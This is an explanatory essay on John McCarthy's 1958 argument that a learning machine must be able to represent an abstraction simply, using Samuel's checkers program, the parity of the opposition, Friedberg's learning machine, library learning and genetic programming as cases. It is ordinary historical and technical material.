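# McCarthy's argument that machines must represent abstractions simply, and the logic-based tradition in AI

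## Learning programs and formal logic in 1958

Logic-based artificial intelligence is the research tradition in which machines hold knowledge as sentences of formal logic and decide what to do by drawing inferences from them. It goes back to *Programs with Common Sense*, a short paper that the American mathematician John McCarthy read at a symposium in England in November 1958. McCarthy argued that a machine can probably discover an abstraction (a concept or rule that covers many particular cases) only if it can represent that abstraction relatively simply. He added that language was the only known way to express abstractions. So he proposed a program, the advice taker, that would reason in sentences. He explained it by comparing it with programs his audience already knew, including one that learned to play checkers and one that proved theorems of logic.

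### McCarthy and the Teddington symposium

McCarthy was 31 and had just become an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His 1951 Princeton doctorate was on differential equations, but he had been interested in thinking machines since a 1948 symposium on the brain. According to Nilsson's *John McCarthy* (2012), McCarthy's first idea was to model a brain and its environment as two interacting finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed number of internal states according to their input. The mathematician John von Neumann urged him to write it up, but McCarthy decided against it. He explained in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that it was a bad idea because one could not represent knowledge in the structure of such an automaton. This was an early form of the objection he would raise in 1958.

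In 1955 McCarthy led the proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and he named it "artificial intelligence" because, he said, he had to call it something. The workshop took place in 1956. He moved to MIT on a fellowship the following year, and there he started an AI project with Marvin Minsky, whom he had known since they were students at Princeton. In the autumn of 1958 he began work on the programming language LISP, whose basic data structure is the list. Lists can be any length and can contain other lists, so they are well suited to holding logical sentences.

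The symposium on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes" ran from 24 to 27 November 1958 at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London. Time's *Machines with Experience*, a news report from the following week, describes psychologists, neurophysiologists and linguists meeting with mathematicians and physicists. The magazine complained that computers had no initiative and "do not learn by experience". Cobb (2023), in *The Representation of Knowledge and the Relevance of Biological Models*, revisits the meeting and its sometimes rowdy debates. Besides McCarthy's proposal, the abstract highlights the first presentation of Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium and one of the first accounts of Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron. Both were designed to recognise patterns, and the Perceptron was an early neural network, the approach that would become the main rival to logic. Clark (2002), in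 *Enclosing the Field*, judged that people largely ignored many of the symposium's ideas until a generation later.

McCarthy's paper has been given three dates. He read it at a conference in November 1958, and Her Majesty's Stationery Office, the British government's publisher, printed it the next year in the first volume of the National Physical Laboratory's *Mechanisation of Thought Processes* (1959). McCarthy's 1986 essay *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* lists the paper under 1960, and its text mentions both what seemed right to him "in 1958" and "the 1960 idea". Both phrases almost certainly refer to this one paper. A reprint he kept on a Stanford computer is also labelled McCarthy (1960), and it wrongly puts the conference in December 1958. The 1960 date appears to be a mistake too. When McCarthy (1963) reissued the paper as a Stanford memo, he gave the correct November dates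 and page numbers, 77 to 84.

### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running in 1952 and, by 1955, one that learned. He showed it on television in February 1956 and published his full account, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, in July 1959, eight months after the symposium. McCarthy knew the work before then, and Samuel credits him with a turn of phrase in a footnote.

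The program chose its moves by looking ahead. It worked out its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those, and so on for at least three moves, and it gave a score to the positions at the end of each line. Then it worked backwards, on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program, and played the move that came out best. Everything therefore depended on the scores, and each score was a weighted sum:

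score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is the difference between the two sides' ratings on one feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move. Each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. Samuel kept one feature, the advantage in pieces, separate from the others and did not let the program change its weight. That term defined the program's goal. He noted that if the sign of this term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and could only learn to play that game better.

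To adjust the other weights, the program needed a measure of its own errors, and it had no teacher to supply one. Samuel used the look-ahead instead, in effect training the program's quick score for a position to predict the slower score from the look-ahead. Suppose the program scores a position at 10 by adding up features, and a move later the look-ahead returns a score of 25. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +15, which suggests that the first score was too low. The features that had raised the first score then deserved more weight, and those that had lowered it deserved less. The program based its changes on a running record, kept for every feature, of how often the sign of that feature's contribution had agreed with the sign of delta. It gave the feature with the best record the maximum weight and scaled the rest to match.

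The program practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to move it away from a set of weights that no small change could improve. In a first series of 28 games the learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the top weight at some point, though by the end the program was described as "a better-than-average player". Samuel slowed down some of the changes and ran a second series. Over its first 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, and the weights were much steadier.

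The second method was memorization, in which the program stored positions it had met along with their look-ahead scores. If it later reached a stored position at the end of a three-move search, the stored score already reflected three more moves of search, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. By 1959 the memory tape held more than 53,000 positions. To keep the tape searchable, Samuel had the program discard positions it seldom used and file the rest under headings such as the number of pieces and which side had "the move", or opposition, which McCarthy would use as his example of an abstraction. With memory alone, the program learned to open well and to recognise most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving it would take at least 20 times as many positions. The program with adjustable weights was strong in the middle game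 but weak in the opening, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy commented only briefly on this work, writing that it is not hard to make machines learn simple changes of behaviour "of a kind which has been anticipated by the programmer". Samuel's own account of his program supports this, although some fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable". The sixteen features in use at any moment came from a list of 38 that Samuel had drawn up. When a feature repeatedly ranked as the least useful, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the one at the top. Samuel had also specified the combinations it could use, such as "feature A favours us and feature B does not". He conceded that the program ought to generate its own features, but he had found no satisfactory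 way to make it do so. Nor could he program some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use, because he could not define them. Samuel also acknowledged that his approach required reprogramming for each new application.

### A little predicate logic

The formal language McCarthy had in mind was most likely part of predicate logic, a language for describing objects, their properties and the relations between them. A few toy blocks on a table can show how it works.

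A predicate is a word for a property or a relation. In the sentence on(Block1, Block2), an example from McCarthy's own later writing, the predicate is "on", and the sentence states that the first block is on the second. A variable is a letter that holds a place open for an object. The expression on(x, Block2) is neither true nor false until something settles what x is. One way to settle it is with a quantifier, which is the logician's "all" or "some". Written ∃x on(x, Block2), the expression becomes the sentence "there is some x that is on Block2". The quantifier for "all" is ∀, and with an arrow for "if … then" it yields general rules:

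∀x ∀y (on(x, y) → covered(y))

In English: whatever x and y may be, if x is on y, then y is covered.

A premise is a sentence taken as given in a piece of reasoning. Here there are two premises, the rule just stated and the fact on(Block1, Block2). Since the rule holds for every x and y, it holds for these two blocks, which gives on(Block1, Block2) → covered(Block2). Modus ponens is the rule of inference that derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Applied to the fact and this implication, it gives covered(Block2).

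A child could do this reasoning, and McCarthy meant it to be that simple. He complained that machines could do some things that take high intelligence in people but could not manage the most elementary verbal reasoning. The notation allows a short rule to cover many cases. The rule about covered blocks is one line long and applies to any number of blocks, including blocks nobody had thought of when writing it. By contrast, an entry on Samuel's memory tape stood for a single position, or at most for that position and its mirror images.

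### Logic as the subject matter and logic as the language

Programs that handled formal logic already existed. The best known was the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw. McCarthy later remembered Newell and Simon as the people furthest ahead in the field in 1956. Newell, Simon and Shaw tested the program on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to set out the principles of mathematical logic. For each theorem, the program had to find a proof, a chain of permitted steps leading to it from the axioms and from theorems already established. It proved 38 of the first 52, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* adds that the three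 men wrote this up with the program as a co-author, and that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the article.

Finding a proof requires search, because many steps are permitted at each point and most lead nowhere. A program therefore needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. One example comes from the Geometry Program, which Herbert Gelernter was writing at IBM with McCarthy as a consultant. Minsky had suggested during the Dartmouth summer that a program proving geometry theorems should use a diagram, as a pupil does, and try to prove only statements that are true in the diagram. This greatly reduces the search.

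McCarthy asked where such a rule is kept. The Geometry Program worked on statements about lines and angles written in a formal language, but the advice about the diagram was not one of those statements. It was built into the program's instructions and the order in which the machine carried them out, so changing it required someone who knew the code to rewrite it. The same was true of the Logic Theory Machine. McCarthy wrote in *Programs with Common Sense* that the formal system was the subject matter in both, while "the heuristics were all embodied in the program". Both programs worked on logic roughly as Samuel's worked on checkers.

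McCarthy wanted to express the heuristics in the language too. "Do not try to prove what is false in the diagram" would then be stored in the machine's memory alongside sentences about lines and angles, and the machine could use it as a premise. Someone could then improve the machine by telling it something. In a later note on *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy called it probably the first paper in which logic is the method of representing information in the computer's memory and "not just the subject matter of the program". The claim to priority seems fair, though it rests on a plan. In November 1958 nobody had started programming the advice taker, and McCarthy still hoped to work out the heuristics in another paper first.

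McCarthy's proposal for telling things to machines begins with a discussion of learning because he regarded telling as the first stage. Once a machine could take advice, he thought, it might be possible to advise it on how to learn. His ultimate objective was "to make programs that learn from their experience as effectively as humans do", and he warned his audience that they might not realise how far off it was. The best learning program of the day, Samuel's, could only reweigh and reshuffle the features that Samuel had given it. McCarthy asked the symposium what a machine would need in order to learn from experience as well as a person does.

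## The claim that an abstraction must be simple to represent

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy discussed a principle that decides certain endings in checkers, which players call the opposition or "the move". Samuel's program could not discover this principle, and McCarthy wrote that no scheme in use or under discussion could discover anything so abstract. He wrote that a machine capable of discovering it "must be able to represent this abstraction in some relatively simple way". He did not prove this claim, and he introduced it with the words "it seems most likely".

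### The argument step by step

The paper moves quickly from the example to the claim. The reasoning between them goes roughly like this:

1. A learning machine selects a rule or a behaviour from among those that it can represent.
2. It finds new ones by changing what it already has, or by trying out candidates one after another.
3. Some abstractions have only a very long representation, or one whose many scattered parts are useless until all of them are in place. Such changes and trials will hardly ever produce these.
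4. Therefore an abstraction that the machine can discover has a relatively simple representation in that machine.

The premise that learning selects among things the machine can represent is nearly true by definition. The argument depends mainly on the step about long and scattered representations, which is a claim about probability, and this explains McCarthy's hedge. A language with 20 symbols has 3.2 million expressions of five symbols, and a machine that tests a billion a second could test them all in a few milliseconds. The language has about 10²⁶ expressions of 20 symbols, which would take the same machine more than three billion years. McCarthy's own evidence on this point came from attempts to find useful behaviours by random search.

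A machine can still reach a long expression if it can build it in pieces that each improve its play a little. McCarthy never defined "simple", but he was concerned with changes in behaviour, so the word has to mean both that the expression is short and that the machine can reach it by making a small change to what it already has.

McCarthy concludes that a simple representation is necessary for a machine to discover an abstraction, but not that it is sufficient. A machine whose language can state the opposition in one line may still never find that line, because it lacks the right experience or searches in the wrong place.

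### Five requirements for a system that is to evolve intelligence

McCarthy set the condition among five features that he thought a system would need, at the least, to reach human intelligence by its own development:

1. It can represent every behaviour, because it can construct arbitrary automata or write programs in a general-purpose language.
2. It can express interesting changes in behaviour in a simple way.
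3. It can improve every aspect of its behaviour except the most routine, including the mechanism that does the improving.
4. It has, or evolves, concepts of partial success, because clear successes and failures come too rarely on difficult problems.
5. It can create subroutines, which are pieces of program that other procedures use as units. It also needs some concept of which subroutines are interesting or powerful, since a subroutine is not usually good or bad in itself.

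Samuel's program did well on the test of partial success because delta measured its errors long before the game ended. It failed most of the other tests because it could not learn to use features outside Samuel's list or change its own learning routine.

Representing every behaviour is easier than representing changes in behaviour simply. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any computation, so some table of instructions makes it play checkers with full knowledge of the opposition. But someone who wanted to add that knowledge to an existing table might have to rewrite much of it. McCarthy therefore concentrated on the second requirement, that changes be simple to express. He held that it must be possible to tell a program something before the program can learn it, and a teacher needs short expressions as much as a searching machine does. He planned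 to work only on the ability to be told things in the early versions of his program.

### The opposition as a count of pieces

Pask's *Checkers for the Novice* defines the opposition by pairing off pieces. When both sides have the same number of pieces, the player matches each piece with an enemy piece, treats the board as otherwise empty, and works out who will make the last move. Whoever will make it has the opposition. In the simplest case, each side has one king, White's on square 4 in one corner and Black's on square 29 in the opposite corner, and it is White's turn. As the kings approach each other, Black always has to retreat. After White's fifth move in Pask's line of play, Black's king is on the edge of the board with two possible moves, and White can capture it after either.

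A player can get the same answer by counting the pieces of both colours in four of the board's eight columns, the alternate ones headed by squares 1 to 4. If the forces are equal and the count is odd, the player whose turn it is has the opposition. In Pask's example, White's king is in one of these columns and Black's is not, so the count is one and White has the opposition.

The count works because an ordinary move takes a piece diagonally into a neighbouring column, so it always puts one piece into the four columns or takes one out. White's move turns an odd count into an even one, and Black's reply makes it odd again. The same player therefore keeps the opposition as long as nobody captures a piece. A capture can change this, because the jumping piece lands two columns away and the captured piece leaves the board.

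John Paterson, a Scottish parish schoolmaster, set out this rule in a letter of 1841, which Anderson printed in *The Game of Draughts Simplified* in 1852. Under an earlier rule from William Payne, players paired up the men, added up the squares between the members of each pair, and compared the total with the number of men. If one figure was odd and the other even, the player to move had the opposition. Paterson showed that the older rules all reduce to his. The players who used them spoke English and could count, so they already had a language in which the simple rule takes one line, but they had not found it. This illustrates that being able to represent a rule simply does not guarantee discovering it.

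Counting is also only part of the principle. Pask calls the opposition irrelevant in the opening and the middle game. It matters in some endings, where it can turn a draw into a win or save a player who is a piece down. In one ending analysed by the Checker Maven, a checkers website, White is a man short but wins if there are five pieces in the relevant columns when its turn comes, and otherwise draws. A machine that had discovered the opposition in a useful sense would be able both to do the count and to recognise the kind of position in which it applies.

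### Why no weighted sum can express it

Suppose the only features in a program like Samuel's were the squares of the board, each scoring 1 if it holds a piece and 0 if not. Could any choice of weights distinguish an odd number of pieces from an even number?

Two squares are enough to settle this. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂, and let the program answer "odd" whenever the sum is above some threshold t. It then has four cases to get right:

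- Neither square is occupied (even): 0 ≤ t
- Only the first is occupied (odd): w₁ > t
- Only the second is occupied (odd): w₂ > t
- Both are occupied (even): w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two "odd" lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The line for the empty squares requires t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t and therefore w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the line for both squares. If the program answers "odd" below the threshold instead of above it, the inequalities reverse and the contradiction remains. It also remains on a larger board, which includes the positions where all squares except these two are empty.

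The result still holds if the opposition is taken to concern only positions with equal forces, which would exclude the empty board. Suppose each side has one king, standing either inside or outside the four columns. The count is even when both kings are inside or both are outside, and odd when one is inside and the other is outside. Each of the four weights appears once in the two even cases combined, and once in the two odd cases combined. The two pairs of scores therefore have the same total, so it is impossible for both odd cases to score above the threshold while neither even case does.

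Such a program could play forever without learning the concept of the opposition, because no setting of its weights represents it. In a language with counting, the rule can be stated briefly as "the number of pieces in these columns is odd."

Samuel had put the rule into his program himself. The appendix to his 1959 paper defines a feature called MOVE, which scores 1 if the two sides are level, the remaining pieces total less than 24 (counting two for a man and three for a king), and an odd number of pieces stand in the "move system", his name for the four columns. So Samuel supplied both the count and a rough version of the restriction to endings. In the second series of practice games, the program adjusted the weight of MOVE 91 times. After 42 games the size of that weight was 2⁸, compared with 2¹⁸ for the heaviest feature.

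So McCarthy's example of an undiscoverable abstraction, the opposition, was already in the program he had in mind. Samuel had expressed it as a single number, and the program had learned only how much weight to give it. A small change to one weight was then enough to make use of the opposition, which no change to any weight could have done without that number. This agrees with McCarthy's claim but tests only half of it, because it shows that a poor language can block a discovery without showing how far a better language would help.

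Parity, the property of being odd or even, gives a reason for caution here. A learner might have a language ideally suited to the problem, in which every guess has the form "the number of pieces on these squares is odd". If the right set contains 16 squares, the learner guesses only 15 of them, and each square is as likely to be occupied as empty, then the guess is correct exactly half the time, no better than tossing a coin. A learner that improves its guesses bit by bit therefore gets no sign from its success rate that it is close, even though the correct rule is short and only one square away. McCarthy's separate requirement of partial success addresses this difficulty.

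### Simple in which language?

Paterson understood that a rule may be easier or harder to apply depending on the notation. The squares of the board are usually numbered from 1 to 32, row by row, which makes the columns hard to see. Squares 1 to 4 belong to Paterson's set, 5 to 8 do not, 9 to 12 do, and so on. He proposed giving each square two digits, the first for its column and the second for its row. Only half the squares are in play, so the two digits are always both odd or both even, and a player can find the opposition by counting the pieces on odd-numbered squares. He added that an ordinary move goes from an odd number to an even one or back.

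Samuel renumbered the board for a similar reason. In the usual numbering, the difference between a square and the next one along a diagonal depends on the row. Samuel left out the numbers 9, 18 and 27, so that a move forward to the right always added 4 and a move forward to the left always added 5. The machine could then use four instructions to find every ordinary move in one of these directions for all the pieces at once.

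The length of a rule can depend heavily on the vocabulary available. The parity rule for 16 squares, written as a list of cases using only "and", "or" and "not", needs 32,768 cases, one for each odd arrangement. With a defined word for "exactly one of these two", the rule needs only 15 uses of that word. Predicate logic has "all" and "some" but no counting, and with predicates for pieces and squares alone, no single sentence can express "an odd number" for collections of every finite size. The rule becomes short only after someone adds numbers and the axioms that govern them.

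A theorem from the 1960s might seem to make the choice of language unimportant. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea of measuring the complexity of a thing by the length of its shortest description. Write K_A(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x in the programming language A. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

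|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in A that runs programs in B. Putting it in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x. The length of this A program is the sum of the two lengths, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x. The same argument works with A and B swapped. This result is called the invariance theorem.

The theorem gives little help with McCarthy's problem because the constant c can be large. An interpreter might take 10,000 symbols, while a rule of checkers takes 30. The theorem therefore allows the rule to take 30 symbols in one language and about 10,000 in the other. For any rule, a designer can even make a general-purpose language that expresses it in a single symbol. The constant is negligible only for descriptions much longer than the interpreter, and the abstractions that McCarthy cared about are short.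 The theorem also does not determine whether a small change can reach a description, or which languages express interesting changes simply, because it applies to every pair of languages that meet his requirement of representing all behaviours.

*Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015), an article by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, compares how many pages the rules of chess take up in different formal languages. They take one page in first-order logic, 10⁵ pages in propositional logic, and 10³⁸ pages in the language of finite automata. Russell explains the differences in lecture slides with the same title. First-order logic has one expression, On(color, piece, x, y, t), for any piece on any square at any move. Propositional logic has no variables and treats each complete statement as a unit, so it needs a separate symbol for every combination, such as the white king being on c4 at move 12.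 A finite automaton has a separate state for each arrangement of the whole board, and its description must list the transitions between states.

These estimates are rough, and the slides give only the assumptions behind them: 32 pieces, 64 squares and about 100 moves. But the gaps are so wide that a large error would not matter. The estimates support McCarthy's choice of logic over automata better than anything available to him in 1958.

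Russell also goes a step further than McCarthy. He describes first-order models as "concise—and hence learnable", which makes brevity a reason to expect learning, where McCarthy had made it only a precondition. Whether this is right depends on what one counts as the cost of learning. One cost is evidence. Suppose that a learner chooses among rules that are n bits long and settles on one that fits all its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule will be wrong on less than a fraction ε of new cases, provided that the number of examples m satisfies

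m ≥ (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a rule of 100 bits, a 5% error rate and 99% confidence, this comes to about 1,500 examples, and the number grows only in proportion to the length of the rule. But the learner must also search for the rule, and there are about 10³⁰ rules of 100 bits. "Hence learnable" is therefore fair about how many examples a learner needs, but less fair about how long the search will take, unless something guides it.

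### Machines that extend their own language

If simplicity depends on the language, a machine might get around McCarthy's condition by improving its language. An abstraction that was out of reach could become a short expression once the machine has defined the right terms.

Researchers in inductive logic programming, a field in which programs learn logical rules from examples, call one version of this predicate invention. Suppose a program has the predicates "mother" and "father" and must learn what a grandparent is. It needs four rules, one each for the mother's mother, the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. It would need 1,024 rules for an ancestor exactly ten generations back. But the program can invent a predicate that is true of both mothers and fathers, without being given the name "parent". Two rules define this predicate, and one more covers ten generations.

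Work on program synthesis, in which a machine writes programs to meet a given goal, has a similar method, library learning. The machine looks through programs that solve earlier tasks, finds parts that recur, and saves them as named helpers for use in later programs. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, define the usual aim as compression. The value of a set of helpers is

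Σ (size of the helper) × (number of programs in which it appears)

with a provision against counting the same saving twice. A helper of five elements that appears in ten programs is thus worth 50. This measure gives one answer to McCarthy's worry that a subroutine is not good or bad in itself: a good subroutine is one that makes many other programs shorter. But it is not easy to apply. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding even the single best helper is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

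They also asked sixty participants to rebuild patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from a few basic shapes and seven operations. Participants could save anything they made along the way as a helper. In the first experiment, each target extended an earlier one, so a learner could do well by saving whatever shortened the solutions so far. In the second, targets came in groups of four that shared a hidden component, which rewarded anticipating the rest of the group. Participants completed 92% of the patterns in the first experiment and 82% in the second. The helpers they saved were consistent with the idea that people choose abstractions for the tasks they expect. Neither algorithms that compress past solutions nor programs written by a large language model reproduced this behaviour. The finding comes from a small artificial world, and the researchers deliberately do not specify how people predict future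 tasks, so it does not yet show how to build a machine that chooses abstractions this way.

Notation also matters here. Two programs may do the same thing in different forms, such as x + x and 2x, and a method that compares only their text will miss what they share. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have dealt with this problem. DreamCoder, an early and influential system, stores its programs compactly and extracts common structure from them. Later methods add equations to recognise equivalent programs. Another system, Stitch, guarantees that the abstractions it finds are the best by its own measure, but it cannot use such equations.

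Library learning has also moved into engineering. *ReLay* (November 2026) applies it to code that describes the layout of analog chips. The system adds one abstraction per round, comparing the code each candidate would save with the code needed to define, import and call it. Each blank in a candidate can stay a parameter or be filled with a value that occurs in that place in at least three programs. To keep the library readable, the system allows at most eight parameters and accepts an abstraction only if programs from at least three independent design groups use it. The learned functions sit above layers of built-in primitives and extensions supplied by the system's designers.

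These systems suggest that a designer has to provide only a language in which they can find their first useful helpers. Later abstractions can then be simple when expressed in terms of earlier ones, much as "exactly one of these two" reduced the parity rule from 32,768 cases to 15 steps. A reader might conclude from McCarthy's argument that every important abstraction must already be simple in the language the designer provides, but McCarthy allowed for this alternative when he asked for systems that create their own subroutines.

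The claim holds if one measures simplicity in the language the machine has just before the discovery, including any helpers it has built by then. After the discovery, the machine can give anything a one-word name, so requiring a simple representation at that point would exclude nothing. On this reading, each new helper is itself an abstraction that the machine must be able to reach in a small step, and library learning takes many such steps in succession.

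A system like DreamCoder can extract a helper function only from programs it already has, and before it has built a library, it must find those programs in the original, longer notation. To arrive at the opposition this way, a checkers machine would first need several successful programs that involved counting pieces. The only general method McCarthy knew for producing such programs was to have the machine generate behaviours of every kind and try them out.

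## Searching for behaviours by small random changes

A machine that generates behaviours and tries them out needs a way to represent them. Minsky had proposed nerve nets, which are networks of simple artificial neurons, and McCarthy himself had proposed Turing machines. Richard Friedberg, a medical student, had used computer programs. McCarthy doubted that any of these would get far, partly because interesting behaviours are extremely rare in all three representations. He thought it "even more important" that a small interesting change in behaviour can seldom be represented simply as a change to the net, the machine table or the program. His claim about abstractions depends on both points, and researchers have since tested each.

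### Rare behaviours and a genome made of blueprints

A result by Claude Shannon supports the point about rarity. A circuit with n on/off inputs has 2ⁿ possible input patterns and can output "on" or "off" for each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible behaviours. There are far too few small circuits to cover them. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), cites Shannon's finding that the average behaviour needs about 2ⁿ contacts, which for 30 inputs is roughly a billion. Minsky added that people who build interesting machines rarely run into this problem, presumably because they combine functions already known to be useful. He credited McCarthy with a similar, earlier suggestion that a machine working through all computable functions should place combinations of functions it has already encountered early in the order.

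Whether a search can succeed depends less on how rare its target is than on whether a small change can bring a detectable improvement. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion settings and opens at only one of them, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, a thief needs at most a hundred trials. This is probably why McCarthy gave more weight to his point about small changes.

He illustrated this by asking his audience to imagine human genes as a set of blueprints. A mutation would then be a random change to a drawing, and would usually produce a wart, parts that failed to meet, or an "ungrammatical" blueprint that nobody could translate into an animal. Lengthening an arm, for instance, would require matching changes to the drawings of the bone, muscles, arteries and skin. If only the bone changed, the artery would stop short. Real genes evidently do better, but McCarthy said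 he found it very hard to see how they could be general enough to represent every animal and still allow small mutations to produce so many interesting changes.

### Friedberg's experiment

Friedberg published the first part of *A Learning Machine* in January 1958, during his second year at Harvard Medical School. He had run the tests the summer before at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reports that an IBM 704 simulated a "teacher", a "learner" and a theoretical computer called Herman. The learner wrote programs for Herman, and the teacher checked whether they worked.

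Herman was deliberately simple. Its program always had 64 instructions of 14 bits each and worked on a small store of single bits, but there were still about 10²⁷⁰ possible programs. Friedberg had designed the instruction set so that every pattern of 14 bits was a valid instruction. Random changes therefore couldn't produce an ungrammatical program, which removed one of the three bad outcomes in McCarthy's comparison.

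The problems were about as easy as a programming problem can be. One was to copy a bit from one place in the store to another. Another, Minsky's example, was to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in an assigned place. The teacher reported only success or failure.

The learner scored individual instructions rather than whole programs. For each of the 64 places it kept two instructions, one of them in use, and each one's score reflected how often it had been part of a successful run. It tended to keep the instruction with the better score, and occasionally replaced one with a random new instruction. Friedberg hoped that good instructions would accumulate, place by place, until the whole program was good.

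Herman learned to solve some of the problems, but very slowly. On one of the simplest, it made several hundred thousand errors before its first success. If a larger task consisted of two such parts, and the teacher reported success only when both were right, the expected number of trials would be roughly the square of that number, or around 10¹¹. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that he was "not satisfied by the way it came about". He said he was as far from his goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was from radio.

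In *A Learning Machine*, part two, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the procedure. They compared machines that scored individual instructions with machines that did not, and concluded that such scoring "can aid in the learning process". They also found that dividing a problem into parts and dealing with these in order of difficulty helped.

### Why it did worse than chance

Minsky disagreed with their conclusion. By his account, the original machine took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance, which here means drawing a new random program each time. After a series of modifications and some "priming" with useful instructions, it was still a little worse than chance. Minsky thought each improvement had only made the search more random, and so brought its performance closer to chance. He wanted to see at least some results better than chance before anyone argued that the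 learning mechanism worked.

He explained the failure partly by what he called the "mesa phenomenon". In many difficult problems, a small change to a setting makes either no difference to performance or a very large one. Performance then resembles a landscape of mostly flat tables separated by cliffs, and a search that takes small steps wanders on one table without learning anything. Blind guessing can at least leave the table, because it draws a whole new program each time, which is the largest possible step. Friedberg's second paper attributed the failure partly to the same cause.

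Suppose a task needs instruction A in one place and instruction B in another, and neither achieves anything alone. If the program has neither, it will still fail after adding only A or only B, so the scores don't show that either change was a step forward.

The other part of Minsky's diagnosis was credit assignment, the problem of deciding which of many internal decisions deserve credit for a success. When A and B come together and the program works, the harmless instructions that ran alongside them share the credit. Minsky noted that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit is reasonable only when they contribute more or less independently, which instructions do not. He argued that credit for a working program belongs to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines, and that scoring single instructions could not be expected to work well. He pointed out that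 the real success in the 1959 paper came from dividing problems into parts, and that this demonstration used no scoring mechanism.

Minsky concluded that no learning scheme could be very general unless it reused earlier results in a hierarchy. He also thought that machines would need a graded series of problems, each solvable by simple combinations of methods learned on the previous one. Both conclusions fit McCarthy's 1958 requirements, which included subroutines and concepts of partial success.

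Newell and Simon (1958) responded quickly to Friedberg with *A Learning Machine*, an eight-page comment dated 17 March. In "Generality in Artificial Intelligence", McCarthy later credited Simon with showing that Friedberg's scoring scheme was inferior to a much cruder one, which was to test each program thoroughly and scrap any that was not perfect. McCarthy judged Friedberg's machine more harshly than Minsky did, recalling that it had learned only to move a single bit between memory cells.

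McCarthy traced the defect to the language. Programs can represent any behaviour, he wrote, but small modifications to a program produce "very special" changes in behaviour, especially in machine language when the learner treats every small change to the text as equally likely. He suggested something closer to genetic evolution, in which the system would copy its subroutines, modify some of the copies, and test whether it helped to redirect certain calls from an original to a modified copy. He expected even this to fail unless slightly modified subroutines could produce the useful changes in behaviour, and he thought the system would probably also have to change how many inputs a subroutine takes.

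### Programs as trees

McCarthy wrote in 1986 that no one seemed to have followed up the idea of learning by modifying whole programs. Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh had tried something similar in 1966 with machines made of input-output rules. They mutated a machine one step at a time and kept whichever of the parent and offspring predicted better. The idea soon gained a much larger following. From about 1987, John Koza devoted himself to what became genetic programming. His method keeps a population of programs, scores each one on a task, and lets the better ones produce the next generation by mutation and by exchanging parts.

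*Evolutionary Computing*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, explains why Koza gave up the strings of zeros and ones used in earlier work on evolving solutions. Complex programs are hierarchies of routines that call other routines, and he wanted variation to act on the hierarchy directly. He chose LISP, the language McCarthy had invented, whose expressions are trees. In (× (+ x 3) y), for example, the top branch is a multiplication, which multiplies the smaller tree (+ x 3) by y. Replacing that smaller tree with another, such as (− y 1), always gives a valid expression, and the part swapped in is a unit that already computes something.

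*Jaws 30* (Langdon, 2023) reports that by 1992 Koza's team had published solutions to 81 varied problems using this one technique. Koza's *Genetic Programming II* (1994) includes a test that bears directly on McCarthy's checkers example, because the task was parity. The programs had to determine whether an even number of their inputs were on, using only AND, OR, NAND and NOR. Koza estimated how many programs the system had to try for a 99% chance of success, with and without the ability to evolve its own subroutines.

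| Inputs | Programs tried without subroutines | Programs tried with subroutines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96,000 | 64,000 |
| 4 | 384,000 | 176,000 |
| 5 | 6,528,000 | 464,000 |
| 6 | 70,176,000 | 1,344,000 |

Going from three inputs to six multiplies the work by about 730 in the plain language and by 21 in the language with subroutines. With subroutines, Koza's system also solved parity for 11 inputs. The figures for the plain language show how quickly useful programs become rarer as the task grows, as McCarthy said. Subroutines help by changing the representation, much like adding a defined word for "exactly one of these two".

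Koza later let evolution alter the arrangement of the subroutines. Langdon traces these "architecture-altering operations" to gene duplication in biology. Once a species has two copies of a vital gene, one can change while the other keeps working, and biologists think that myoglobin and haemoglobin arose in this way. Much as McCarthy had suggested in 1986, Koza's operations duplicate a subroutine so that the copies can diverge, and can also add or remove its inputs.

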